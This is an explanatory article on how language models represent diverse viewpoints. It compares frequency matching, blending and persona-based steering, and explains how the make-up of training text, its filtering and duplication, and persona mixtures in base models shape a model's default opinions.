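# Representing diverse viewpoints in language models: personas versus frequency-weighted training data

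## What it means for a language model to represent a viewpoint

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use chatbots and writing assistants built on these models to ask about questions that have no agreed answer, such as drug laws, immigration, and how strict to be with a teenager. The models learned from text that people wrote, and some views appear in that text far more often than others. A model's default answers can therefore repeat common views, including ugly ones, and leave out rarer views.

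A viewpoint is a stance on a question on which informed people differ. Work on representing diverse viewpoints in language models is divided between two ideas. One is to weight each viewpoint by its frequency, whether in the training text or in some population. The other is to keep the speakers separate, so that a model can answer as one kind of person or another instead of giving a single combined answer. Both require first deciding what a model must do to represent a viewpoint, and people mean quite different things by that.

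### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it, as Aboulalaâ (2026) sets out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. This procedure does not check whether a statement is true. In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability marks a passage as typical, not necessarily correct. An often-repeated opinion likewise gains probability whether or not anyone has argued for it well.

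Developers call this first stage pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the first lines of an angry letter to a newspaper, a base model will write more of the letter in the same angry tone. To get an assistant that answers questions, developers add a second stage, post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards are based on people's preferences.

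Both stages leave the model with probabilities, which a decoding method then turns into words. Suppose three possible answers express different viewpoints, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling picks an answer at random according to these probabilities, so over a thousand fresh conversations, about 600 people get the first answer, 300 the second and 100 the third. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest option, so with the same probabilities all thousand people get the first answer, and none see the other two viewpoints, which together have 40 per cent of the probability.

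### Four ways to answer one question

In a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 US adults, 55 per cent wanted marijuana to be legal for medical and recreational use, 33 per cent for medical use only, and 11 per cent not at all (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026, *10 facts about Americans and marijuana*). We can round these figures to 60, 30 and 10 per cent to keep the arithmetic easy, and imagine a thousand people each asking a chatbot what the law should be.

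Under *majority answering*, all thousand people read that marijuana should be fully legal. Under *blending*, they all read something like "policy should balance access with sensible safeguards", which hardly anyone in the survey would pick as their own opinion. *Frequency matching* gives about 600 people the case for full legalisation, 300 the case for medical use only and 100 the case for a ban. Under *answering on request*, each person gets the view they ask for, regardless of how many people hold it. Someone who asks for the prohibitionist's view, which 10 per cent of the public holds, reads it as a prohibitionist would argue it.

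Even when explicitly told to match frequencies, a model can give the majority answer instead. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and ran the request 200 times. The model returned the most likely option about 98 per cent of the time. With two options at 70 and 30 per cent, it returned only the more likely one. When the researchers swapped the percentages, the model switched to the other option, so the instruction did affect its answer.

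Complaints that language models "average" often conflate several of these things. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) includes a critic's warning about a "LinkedIn average", the bland corporate prose that results from pursuing polish, which is a complaint about blending. KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'* reports on a study in which more than 70 models gave similar, safe, consensus-based responses to brainstorming and creative writing prompts, which is closer to majority answering across the whole industry. Researchers often mean a third thing, an average over the people whose preferences guide post-training. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly fits a model to the "average" preference and treats variation between people as noise. Frequency matching does not average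 in this sense, because each reply expresses one undiluted view. A critic may still dislike that a view's popularity determines how likely the model is to express it.

### Personas and pluralism

A model asked for a viewpoint often answers through a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across the text of one speaker, real or invented. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "persona" for the characters that a model learns to simulate during pretraining. The model learns them because predicting how a forum argument continues requires some representation of the people arguing. A persona includes more than a viewpoint. An addiction doctor and a Baptist grandmother may both want marijuana banned and agree on little else, so asking a model for "the case for a ban" is different from asking it to answer as the grandmother.

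Sorensen and colleagues defined three possible goals for how a model represents viewpoints, none of which reduces to another, and their terms are now standard in the field.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. On marijuana, a single reply would have to present full legalisation, medical use only and prohibition, each with its reasons. This differs from blending because the three positions stay distinct. A reply that omits prohibition fails. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, measure coverage (the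 share of the views people hold that appear in the reply) and validity (the share of the views in the reply that people hold). The reply that omits prohibition has coverage of two thirds and validity of 1. Adding prohibition and a fourth position that nobody supports would raise coverage to 1 but lower validity to three quarters. A reply can pass both tests and still mislead by presenting a 10 per cent view and a 60 per cent view as equally popular, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

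*Steerable pluralism* means that a model told to take a perspective gives a response that faithfully reflects it. If a user asks for the view of someone who would keep marijuana illegal, the model should give an argument that such a person would endorse. It fails if it returns to the majority view after a sentence or caricatures the opponent of legalization. Broad labels make caricature more likely because they obscure differences among the people they describe.

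*Distributional pluralism* requires a model to give each answer as often as a specified population does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that if 70 per cent of people hold an opinion, the model should generate it 70 per cent of the time. On the marijuana question, a model succeeds if a thousand replies split 600, 300 and 100, as in frequency matching, and fails if all thousand are identical. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it suits a single user rather badly, because that user sees only one answer and can't tell that someone else got the opposite. The model also repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful, a limitation that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge.

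We should not expect one system to satisfy every definition, because a model that always sets out all three positions cannot also give each one alone at its own rate. Ziems and colleagues raise the more basic worry that each approach either limits which views count as acceptable or follows public opinion as it stands, and that a marginal view can lose out either way.

### Measuring how far a model is from people

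To test a distributional claim, researchers compare two sets of answer shares. The simplest measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P and Q are the two sets of shares and y runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as the smallest fraction of the probability that would have to move between answers to make the two sets match.

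Suppose 0.6 of the public supports full legalisation, 0.3 supports medical use only and 0.1 supports prohibition. Majority answering gives 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. If blending always produced "medical use only", the distance would be ½(0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.7. The compromise is further from the public than the majority view is, because only three people in ten chose it. A model that answers 0.6, 0.4 and 0 scores well, with a distance of just 0.1, even though it never gives the prohibitionist answer. Wu and Bodhwani use a nearly identical example to argue that any such score needs a separate check on the rare answers. When the answers have a natural order, as these do, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each share has to move. Mistaking a prohibitionist for a full legaliser then adds twice as much to the distance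 as mistaking one for a supporter of medical use.

Neither measure specifies what to count as the model's answers. A researcher can read the probabilities of the first token, collect many replies, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people hold each view. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the last two methods on 59 Pew questions about economics. When one post-trained model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, answered in the role of individual participants, the average distance between its combined replies and the real shares was 0.43. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.19. Guessing equal shares for every answer gives a distance of 0.27, so only the direct estimates were more accurate than that guess.

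Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a related gap on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. On an average of 37 per cent of its questions across three models, the answer to which a model assigned the largest percentage was not the one it was most likely to give. They also show that a good score can be a coincidence. In one ranking of 66 countries and regions by how well an Olmo model's stated percentages matched people's opinions, Mongolia came second, though the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and the models' stated percentages tend to be evenly spread too. Accurate percentages are of little use to someone asking a chatbot a question if its replies never reflect them.

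### Whose views are the reference

All the distances above rely on an unexamined notion of "the public." Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone claiming representation must specify what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgements define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both clearly enough to be included in their classification.

The marijuana survey shows why the second item matters. Here are four reference populations from Cerda and Gramlich, each compared with a model whose answers split 60, 30 and 10 percent. The distances exclude people who did not answer.

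| Reference population | Fully legal | Medical only | Not legal | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 55% | 33% | 11% | 0.04 |
| Aged 75 and over | 34% | 51% | 13% | 0.25 |
| Conservative Republicans | 38% | 43% | 19% | 0.22 |
| Liberal Democrats | 80% | 17% | 3% | 0.20 |

The model represents American adults as a whole very well but represents each group among them poorly. The most common answer also depends on which population is used as the reference. Among conservative Republicans and people over 75, it is medical use only.

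A model can match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts an even split overall, so its distance from the population's distribution is zero, but its distance from each group's distribution is 0.6.

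Evaluating steering also requires a reference population, because a model can change its answers in response to a label without matching the people the label describes. Suppose a user repeatedly asks the 60/30/10 model to answer as a conservative Republican, and its answers shift to 5/25/70, with most calling for a ban. The prompt has changed the answers, but their distance from those of real conservative Republicans has risen from 0.22 to 0.51, since fewer than one in five of that group want marijuana banned outright. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing a model's answers with human data before and after steering.

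A reference population also needs a date. Gallup polls found that 12 per cent of Americans favoured legal marijuana in 1969, 70 per cent in 2023 and 64 per cent in 2025, and a model's training text may include arguments from all of those years. The training text is in effect another reference population. A viewpoint's population share is the fraction of a named group of people who hold it, and its corpus share is the fraction of the training text that expresses it. The training text is an unusual reference population because pretraining fits a model to what people wrote on the internet, and nobody selected those people to represent all US adults, as Pew did with its respondents.

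## How the make-up of the training text sets a model's default views

### From shares of text to probabilities

Suppose that a hundred documents in a training text contain the words "marijuana should be". In sixty of them the next word is "legal", in thirty it is "prescription-only" and in ten it is "banned", and each of these counts as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. At every such point the training procedure charges the model a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.9 pays 0.11, and a model that gave it 0.1 pays 2.30. Researchers call the average penalty the cross-entropy loss:

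L(q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Here p(y) is the share of documents that continue with y, and q(y) is the model's probability for y. Training searches for the q that makes the loss as small as possible. A model that gives each option a third pays 1.10 on average. A model that bets nearly everything on "legal", with 0.98 for it and 0.01 for each alternative, pays almost nothing on sixty documents but 4.61 on each of the other forty, and averages 1.85. A model that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 pays 0.90, and no other probabilities do better. Splitting the loss in two shows why:

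L(q) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the text.

Training moves the model toward that point in small steps. If the model currently gives "legal" a probability of q, each document that continues with "legal" raises the model's internal score for that word in proportion to 1 − q, and each document that continues differently lowers it in proportion to q. When q is 0.5, sixty documents raise the score by 0.5 each and forty lower it by 0.5 each, so it rises overall. When q is 0.6, sixty documents raise it by 0.4 each and forty lower it by 0.6 each. Both totals are 24, so the score stays the same.

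Pretraining on its own tends towards frequency matching, so a view expressed in 10 per cent of the relevant text tends to appear in about 10 per cent of the model's answers. The match is exact only for an ideal model that learns every context separately from unlimited data. Real models apply what they learn from one passage to similar ones, so the shares in the text influence their output without fully determining it. The relevant shares also depend on the preceding words. After "As a Baptist pastor, I believe", they are the shares among continuations of documents with similar openings. A model's default view is its answer when the prompt gives little information about who is speaking.

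### Why the text does not match the public

The training loss is computed over tokens, so people who write more have more influence on the model. For example, in a population of 100, 60 people might belong to group A and write one document each, while the other 40 belong to group B and write four each. Group A then supplies 60 documents and group B 160, so A makes up 60 per cent of the population but only 27 per cent of the corpus (60/220). A model that learned this text perfectly would express A's view about a quarter of the time. With greedy decoding, it would never express A's view, even though most people hold it. Group B supplies most of the text whenever its members write, on average, more than 1.5 times as many documents as A's members.

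A group's weight in the corpus is the product of five quantities: the number of its members, the number of documents each one writes, the chance that a crawler collects a document, the chance that the document survives filtering, and the number of copies. An opinion poll measures only the number of members.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of these distortions. OpenAI built the training text of GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8 and 15 per cent are women or girls. Harassment also drives some people off large platforms. If they set up their own sites, crawlers are less likely to find those sites because few other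 pages link to them. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people who blog about age discrimination.

The location and language of the training text matter too. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google researchers had filtered C4 from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 per cent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. The true gap is probably smaller, since many websites rent servers abroad.

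When a language has little web text, a few publishers can supply much of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state media in FineWeb, a large open corpus, and its multilingual companion. State outlets supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0 per cent in Russian and 0.2 per cent in Chinese, which have far more text from other sources. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, including the public broadcasters that supplied 6.8 per cent of the Māori pages.

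A view can also gain a larger share of the training text when its opponents withdraw theirs. State media made up 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the final rise, from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to 93 per cent, mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers while most controlled outlets did not. They used 2025 judgements about who controls each outlet for every year, but using 2022 judgements still gives a rise from 33 to 82 per cent.

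Copying also gives a view more weight in the training text, and it hides where the text came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open corpus, for long runs of words shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was 24 per cent among documents that mention political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so an audit based on web addresses would miss most of them. Waight and colleagues also found that further training on such articles made a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government.

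Some copies are the same page collected again. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus many times. Li and colleagues collected 118 million state media articles, or 58 million without the repeats.

### What filters remove

Developers filter raw web text before training because it is full of spam, pornography and broken pages. The makers of the C4 dataset discarded every page that contained any word from a list of about 400 "bad" words, originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues restored the discarded pages and ran a dialect classifier over them. They found that the filter had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Less than a third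 of the discarded text was mainly sexual. The rest included medical, legal and political pages, and mentions of sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

If a filter removed 42 per cent of group A's documents and 6.2 per cent of group B's, group A's share of the corpus would fall from 27 to 19 per cent.

Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers already consider good. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, point out that many of these filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as the standard, and argue that nobody can assemble a corpus without adopting some view of whose language is good. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) also says that such filters involve value judgements, and lists corpora whose developers chose not to use them, including RefinedWeb and Dolma.

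A newer audit suggests that these choices make a large difference. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve corpora for African American Language, their term for the same variety of English. It appeared in 0.12 per cent of documents in both RefinedWeb and Dolma, in 0.007 per cent of RedPajama, and in 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Of the 16 automatic filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English of White Americans. Filters are only part of the cause. The web contains few transcripts of natural conversation to begin with, although most of the 16 filters rated them above song lyrics and tweets.

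The text that remains is often a poor record of how its supposed speakers talk. Three annotators, all native speakers, judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Many looked machine-made, and others were company posts imitating the style to sell something. About 12 per cent of the documents the classifier picked out of C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. A model that learns how a group talks from advertisements and lyrics could end up caricaturing that group.

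These audits measure dialect, which is only loosely related to viewpoint. Black Americans disagree with one another about marijuana law, and many write in standard English. The audits show that filters change whose writing is in the training text. Any effect on the opinions in that text depends on how much the views of people whose writing was removed differ from the views of those whose writing was kept.

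### How hostile and false views gain weight

The same multiplication can make most of the text on a subject support a fringe belief. Suppose 5 people in a hundred believe that a vaccine contains a tracking chip, and each writes one post saying so. The other 95 think the idea is silly, but only 2 of them write a rebuttal. Five of the seven documents then assert the claim, a corpus share of 71 per cent for a belief with a population share of 5 per cent. If sympathisers make two copies of each of the five posts, the corpus share rises to 88 per cent.

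Bender and colleagues argue that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the population. They base this partly on who stays online, citing research which documented that people on Twitter lost their accounts after receiving death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Their claim is an inference from how the text is produced and collected, as they did not count such views in a corpus and compare the result with a survey. They do cite a count that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training text.

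Blocklists are a weak remedy because a hateful argument may contain none of the listed words. A blocklist can remove a discussion of same-sex marriage and keep a politely worded racist essay.

Hostility can also appear as a slight difference in tone, repeated across millions of pages. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention particular ethnic groups. These words were positive 73.2 per cent of the time in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent of the time in those mentioning "Arab". A question-answering model whose pretraining had used C4 showed the same bias when choosing which of two people was, for example, the bad driver. The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent from Al Jazeera's, so the choice of sources matters. However, Dodge and colleagues say they had not shown that the text caused the model's answers.

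### Political opinions in the text and in the model

Audits of dialects and publishers don't show whether a model's opinions follow the opinions in its training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured both in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training texts do not overlap. They drew a uniform random sample from each corpus, with 500,000 documents for OLMo's main corpus and 200,000 for most of the others, and left out code, mathematics and documents not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one of the two labels was neutral, the researchers used the other label, and if one was left and the other right, they used Gemma's.

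| Training text | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
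| Fine-tuning examples | OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. All the ratios above 2.55 came from post-training data. Roughly 95 per cent of the pretraining documents were neutral.

The labels contain errors. On news articles that experts had rated, the classifier identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Ceron and colleagues checked the result by sorting documents by news outlet. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the documents they could match, but 74 of the 94 outlets on their list leaned left, which weakens the check. The ratios also describe only the text, with "left" defined by American party politics. Whether 1.77 to 1 over-represents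 the left depends on the population used for comparison.

For the second half of the study, Ceron and colleagues had another language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as environmental protection and limits on migration. A training text's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a stance of 0.59. To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that match European voters with parties, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement under varied wordings. Across seven pairs of a model and a training text, the average correlation between the model's stances and the text's was 0.88.

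Each correlation is based on eight data points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2 and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. The Pythia correlation is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to Pythia's many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairs involve versions of OLMo 3. Averaging within each model family first, so that every family counts once, lowers the overall figure to 0.82.

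A more serious problem is that the four pretraining texts are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Falcon2 would probably match OLMo's text about as well as its own, so the result links the models to English web text in general but is weak evidence about the effect of any particular corpus. Correlation also doesn't measure scale. If every stance in a model were half as strong as in its training text, the correlation would still be 1, so a high value doesn't confirm that the model has learned the actual share of each view in the text.

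Ceron and colleagues did not change a corpus to see whether the model changed with it, and they describe their finding as an association. Other researchers have made controlled changes to the mix of opinions in training text, which provide better evidence of cause. Still, the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way on these policies as its later versions did, so its post-training data may have strengthened the lean but is very unlikely to have started it.

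### People missing from the answers

A model's output can be more lopsided than the population even when nobody asks about politics or identity. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had five chat models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, write 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in their private lives. The prompts didn't mention race, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, mostly using Florida voter records in which people state their own race, and divided each group's share of characters by its share in the US census. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match.

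In stories about equals, the median ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. For minority races, it ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in workplace stories. The small size of these groups cannot explain the gap, because the ratio already adjusts for group size.

The training text may explain part of it. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024) found that powerful groups dominate English text in frequency, while subordinate groups hardly appear. The models' repeated use of a few names probably explains some of the rest. "Sarah" appeared 11,699 times in the 75,000 classroom stories about equals, and "Maria" 550 times. All five were finished chat models, so the study cannot separate the effect of the training text from those of post-training and sampling.

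Maria became far more common when the prompt called for a star student helping a struggling one. She was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, whereas Sarah was the star nearly twice as often as the struggling student. Counting characters without looking at their roles would have made Latina representation seem to improve.

More recent measurements are less consistent. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (November 2026) reviews patient cases that models write for training doctors and nurses. It reports that minority and low-income patients were too common in some models' cases and too rare in others'. One set of scenarios about older patients included few gay, transgender or Indigenous people. In another study, a further round of prompting changed the patients' racial mix but did not make it match real disease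 rates.

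## A pretrained model as a mixture of the people who wrote its data

A base model's answers roughly follow the share of each view in its training text, but this does not show whether the model has learned which views the same people hold. Suppose that 60 per cent of the authors who write about drug policy want both legal marijuana and shorter prison sentences, and the other 40 per cent want neither. If a model had learned a single average author, its answers to the two questions would be independent. It would produce texts that support both policies 36 per cent of the time, oppose both 16 per cent of the time, and support just one 48 per cent of the time, although none of the authors supports just one. If a model had learned two kinds of author, 60 per cent of its texts would support both policies and 40 per cent would oppose both. A survey that asked about only one policy could not distinguish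 the two models, because each policy would have 60 per cent support in both.

Several researchers argue that a base model is a persona mixture, a weighted collection of possible speakers that the context narrows down. If they are right, a minority view survives pretraining as the view of a particular kind of speaker, and the practical problem is how to get the model to write as that speaker.

### The mixture formula

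The account has a compact mathematical form:

p(text | context) = Σ p(text | context, z) p(z | context)

The left side is the probability of the next stretch of text, given everything before it. The letter z stands for a kind of speaker, and the sum runs over all kinds. The term p(text | context, z) is the probability that a speaker of kind z would write this text at this point. The weight p(z | context) is the probability that the writer is of kind z, given the context so far. The weights add up to 1.

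Each kind of speaker starts with a weight, or prior, that depends on how much text that kind of speaker contributed. Each clue in the context then changes the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability that that kind of speaker would have produced the clue, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 letters to newspapers about marijuana, a majority type of writer sent 800 and a minority type sent 200, so the prior probability that a minority writer sent a given letter is 0.2. The phrase "gateway drug" appears in 20 of the minority's letters (10 per cent) and 8 of the majority's (1 per cent). If a letter contains the phrase, the probability that a minority writer sent it is 20/28, or about 0.71.

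The change in weights affects what the model writes next. If minority writers call for a ban in 90 per cent of their letters and majority writers in 5 per cent, the model calls for a ban 22 per cent of the time when a letter has no clues about which group the writer belongs to. After "gateway drug", it does so 66 per cent of the time. A second phrase that is equally strong evidence of a minority writer, and independent of the first, would raise the minority's weight from 0.71 to 0.96.

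A very rare type of writer needs much more evidence to gain substantial weight. If a type wrote one letter in a thousand, a phrase ten times as common in its letters as in the others raises its weight only to about 1 per cent, and it takes three such phrases to reach 50 per cent. In practice, each further phrase adds less than this arithmetic suggests, because a person who writes "gateway drug" is already more likely to write "protect our kids". A model can therefore contain a rare view and still almost never produce it in reply to a plain question.

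The model's output also becomes part of its context. Once it has sampled an opening sentence that a prohibitionist would write, the prohibitionist's weight increases and the rest of the letter tends to agree with the opening. Under greedy decoding, the letter usually opens with words the majority would write, which makes the majority speaker even more likely.

### From a toy encyclopedia to the persona selection model

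Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believe one set of statements, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The three types were equally common, and each article consisted of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the model then generated, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author, and 36 per cent fitted only an O-type author. A model that imitated an average of the authors would have mixed A and B statements in nearly every article.

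A simple linear classifier also identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89 per cent of what it wrote was A-type. He concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to hold a belief about a statement on which its authors disagree, and that only the individual authors it imitates have beliefs.

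Real authors are messier than this, but Andreas points to similar results with real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the model predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the model wrote.

Lin and colleagues built a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were truthful. The share rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts included only unrelated questions, so they did not reveal any of the answers. The model could already produce many of the less common, correct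 answers, and a context that suggested a careful speaker made them more likely, although 42 per cent of the answers attributed to Professor Smith were still wrong.

People who work on AI safety often call the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, terms that spread in 2022. The distinction resembles the one between the laws of physics and the people who live under them. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, so the result is evidence about the student rather than the laws. Similarly, a hateful answer in one context is good evidence about the character that context evoked, but much weaker evidence about how the model would answer in another context.

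The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this account to post-training. They propose that a model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining, and that post-training updates that distribution, using each training example as evidence. Personas that would have given the assistant's reply in an example gain weight, and the others lose weight. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift the assistant's persona further.

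The persona selection model explains some otherwise strange results. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. The bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but people who used those names lived when there were 38. For viewpoints, this means that a cue that raises the weight of one opinion also raises the weight of whatever else the people who usually hold it wrote, whether or not the user wanted that.

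Marks and colleagues do not claim that the assistant is one consistent persona, that models always stay in character, or that personas explain everything an assistant does.

### Base models and their tuned versions as stand-ins for people

If a base model is a mixture of speakers and post-training concentrates it on one assistant, the base model should be better at writing what ordinary people would write. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested this by comparing base models with the tuned versions their developers made from them. They took real conversations, removed one person's next message, and had each model write eight replacements. All the models received the transcript, but only the tuned models were also instructed to continue as the user.

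The main score, MAUVE, sorts messages into clusters by meaning and compares how the human and the model-written messages spread across the clusters. A model loses points for writing things that people don't write, and also for never writing things that people do. A score of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. The full results cover six pairs on five collections of conversations:

| Conversations | Base models | Tuned models |
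|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| Chats with AI systems (WildChat) | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| Chats with AI systems (LMSYS) | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| Booking and tourist enquiries (MultiWOZ) | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Trip planning (DialOp) | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

The base model beat its tuned version in 28 of the 30 comparisons. On the first three collections, every base model except Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.95 and 0.97, the range Kang and colleagues emphasise. The last two collections show that base models are far from perfect imitators when the speaker has a task to complete. Those samples were also smaller, so comparisons between collections are rough.

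Perplexity, another of their measures, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between at each step. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on messages by people and 16.5 on its own. After tuning, the model had a perplexity of 32.2 on people's messages and 2.8 on its own, so it predicted its own writing much better than theirs. Eight replies by the tuned model to the same thread amounted to about 4.1 distinct ones, compared with 6.4 for the base model.

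In one trip-planning conversation, the traveller had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other person opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real traveller and the base model both replied that they were fine, while the tuned model asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

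These results support the idea that base models retain a wide range of speakers, but they are weak evidence about opinions, because MAUVE measures whether the messages as a whole resemble human ones. A base model could score 0.96 on Reddit and still produce a minority opinion half as often as Reddit's users do. The tuned models were also given a different prompt, so the gap between them and the base models reflects the prompt as well as the training. And since Reddit threads are common in pretraining text, the base models may have been trained on some of the test conversations.

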